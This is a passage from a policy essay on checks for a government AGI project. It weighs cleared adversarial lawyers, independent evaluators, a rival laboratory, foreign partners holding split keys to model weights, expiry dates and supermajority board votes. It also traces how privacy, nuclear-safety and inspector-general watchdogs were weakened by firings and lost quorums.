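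| Rival laboratory | Technical details it can understand | None | Weeks | Whoever funds the laboratory |
| Foreign partners | Whatever the agreement entitles them to know | A vote or a key | At once, if the project needs consent first | Any partner, by leaving |
| Expiry date | What the project tells Congress | Congress, by not renewing | Up to the length of the term | Congress, by extending or repealing it |

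One possible check is to have lawyers with security clearances argue against each safety case. The secret surveillance court already uses similar advisers. The 2015 law that ended the bulk collection of phone records requires the court to keep at least five cleared outsiders available and normally to call on one when a case raises a new or important legal question. Because judges choose these advisers, the president can't fire them. But they need clearances, which the executive controls. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms that had worked for his opponents. Four of the firms sued, and trial judges blocked the orders against them.

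Independent evaluators such as METR know how to look for dangerous behavior, but METR could not publish much of its best evidence about Anthropic because the company objected. Congress could give evaluators of a state project a legal right of access and require them to send their findings to its committees the same day. Without that right, managers who disliked a result could stop inviting the evaluators.

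A second laboratory might be better at spotting technical mistakes. The United States has had two nuclear weapon design laboratories since 1952, when it opened Livermore in California, and scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore now review each other's work. They have the clearances and knowledge to understand it, and they take some professional satisfaction in finding flaws. However, the government opened Livermore partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. A second AGI laboratory could likewise race the first, and its scientists might exaggerate their rival's faults to win funding.

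Foreign governments can be a useful check because an American president can't fire them. The Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the atomic bomb, but that veto was only a promise and lasted less than five years. From 1959 to 1963, Britain had a physical veto over American Thor missiles on its soil, because launching one required both a British officer's key and an American officer's key.

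An AI project could encrypt the model's weights and split the key among *n* partners so that at least *k* of them would have to act together to unlock the model. Any *n* − *k* + 1 partners could then block its use by refusing. If four of five partners were needed, for example, any two could stop it. But whoever runs the data center could copy the weights once they were unlocked, so the veto works best before training starts. Partners might also vote for their own commercial or military interests rather than for safety.

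Partners would also struggle to check that a paused project stayed paused. Inspectors can measure uranium, but a forbidden training run leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from a permitted one. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a national laboratory to develop chips that won't run without a valid license. She cites a RAND estimate that this might take several years, and another proposal's estimate that good prototypes of a more flexible design would take about 18 months of concerted work. If the faster forecasts are right, either could arrive too late.

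If the project's legal authority expired every six months, the project would stop unless Congress renewed it, whereas a program now continues unless Congress acts to end it. In the middling example, action by Congress would then take at most six months, and three on average, instead of 17. The total correction time would fall from 36 months to between 19 and 25, close to the 23 months available if superintelligence arrives in late 2028.

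The expiry date on the phone records law led to reform only after the public learned how the law was being used. Congress extended the law in 2010 and 2011, when many members did not understand that the NSA was using it to collect nearly everyone's records. Snowden had revealed the program by the next deadline, June 1, 2015, and Congress changed the law within a day of its expiry. If a secret AGI project had an expiry date, Congress would probably renew it routinely unless members had to see the safety findings before they voted.

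### How long the watchdogs last

The privacy board that took seven months to report on the phone records could not start a similar inquiry for much of 2025. In January, Trump removed two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and the chair was already due to leave. That left one member, a Republican, on a board that normally has five. According to The Record, the remaining member could not open or close projects, but staff could continue work the board had already approved.

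LeBlanc and Felten sued, and a trial judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling while the government appealed, then put the case on hold in October to wait for the Supreme Court (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The case was still undecided in November 2026, 22 months after the removals, when James (2026) urged the judges to side with the fired members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. In the worked example, a dispute that long over an AI watchdog could use up nearly all of the time before late 2028.

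The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Hastings-Woodhouse suggests as a model for choosing experts, has weakened without any mass firing. The board inspects the government's nuclear weapons plants and should have five members, no more than three of them from one party. A retirement in January 2025 left two members, one short of the quorum needed for formal decisions. Another member's term ended that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Congress's auditors warned, in a report described by The Spokesman-Review, that after a year without a quorum the board could offer little more than nonbinding advice.

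Lee was still the board's only member in August 2026, when a campaign appeal on nuclear-news, *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), blamed both Republican and Democratic administrations for the empty seats. That summer, the board's chair told Congress that it could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases, according to Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, an article about Nevada's nuclear site. The law entitles the board to access. An AGI board with the same legal right could also be denied access, and it would have months rather than years to resolve the dispute.

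Inspectors general, whom Hastings-Woodhouse considers for the audit job, are no safer. In April 2020 Trump fired the one who had alerted Congress to the complaint about Ukraine the year before. In January 2025 he fired about 17 more, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. A judge ruled that September that the firings were illegal but did not reinstate them, partly because Trump could give the notice and fire them again. The secretary of defense can also block some of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations to protect national security, although Congress must then be told.

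In June 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to protect such officials. Its six-to-three ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* let the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause and overruled a precedent from 1935. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar bodies at will. Turley's *Slaughter Leaves Zombie Commission* (2026) reports that Trump had removed the members of the Election Assistance Commission less than two weeks after the ruling. On the day of the ruling, the Court also made an exception for the Federal Reserve, citing its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board could not claim.

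Hastings-Woodhouse published her design nine months before *Slaughter*, and the ruling creates a dilemma for it. Ordering a halt almost certainly counts as using executive power, so the president could fire the members of a board that can do so. Limiting the board to investigating and advising would give a better argument for protecting its members from being fired, though the Court hasn't settled that question, and would leave the board unable to halt anything.

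Congress can still set voting rules, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and these could make firing members much less useful. The important choice is what happens when a board has too few members to vote. At the privacy board and the nuclear safety board, empty seats weaken oversight while the programs continue. If the law instead forbade a training run without the Board's approval, empty seats would stop the project.

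Suppose the AI board had five seats, with at most three for one party, and every new training run needed four votes. At least one vote would have to come from outside the president's party. If the president fired the two members from outside the party, the remaining three could not approve a run until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The law would have to require four votes, not four-fifths of the members still serving, or those three could approve a run by themselves.

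The Congressional Research Service warns that supermajority rules can leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all, and a deadlock could stop a safe model as easily as a dangerous one. A president whose party controlled the Senate could get around the rule by filling the opposition's Board seats with loyalists who belonged to no party. Any president could also order training to begin without a vote. Stopping it would then depend on an engineer who refused, a duty officer who carried out the pause, or a Board member who could tell Congress without going to prison.
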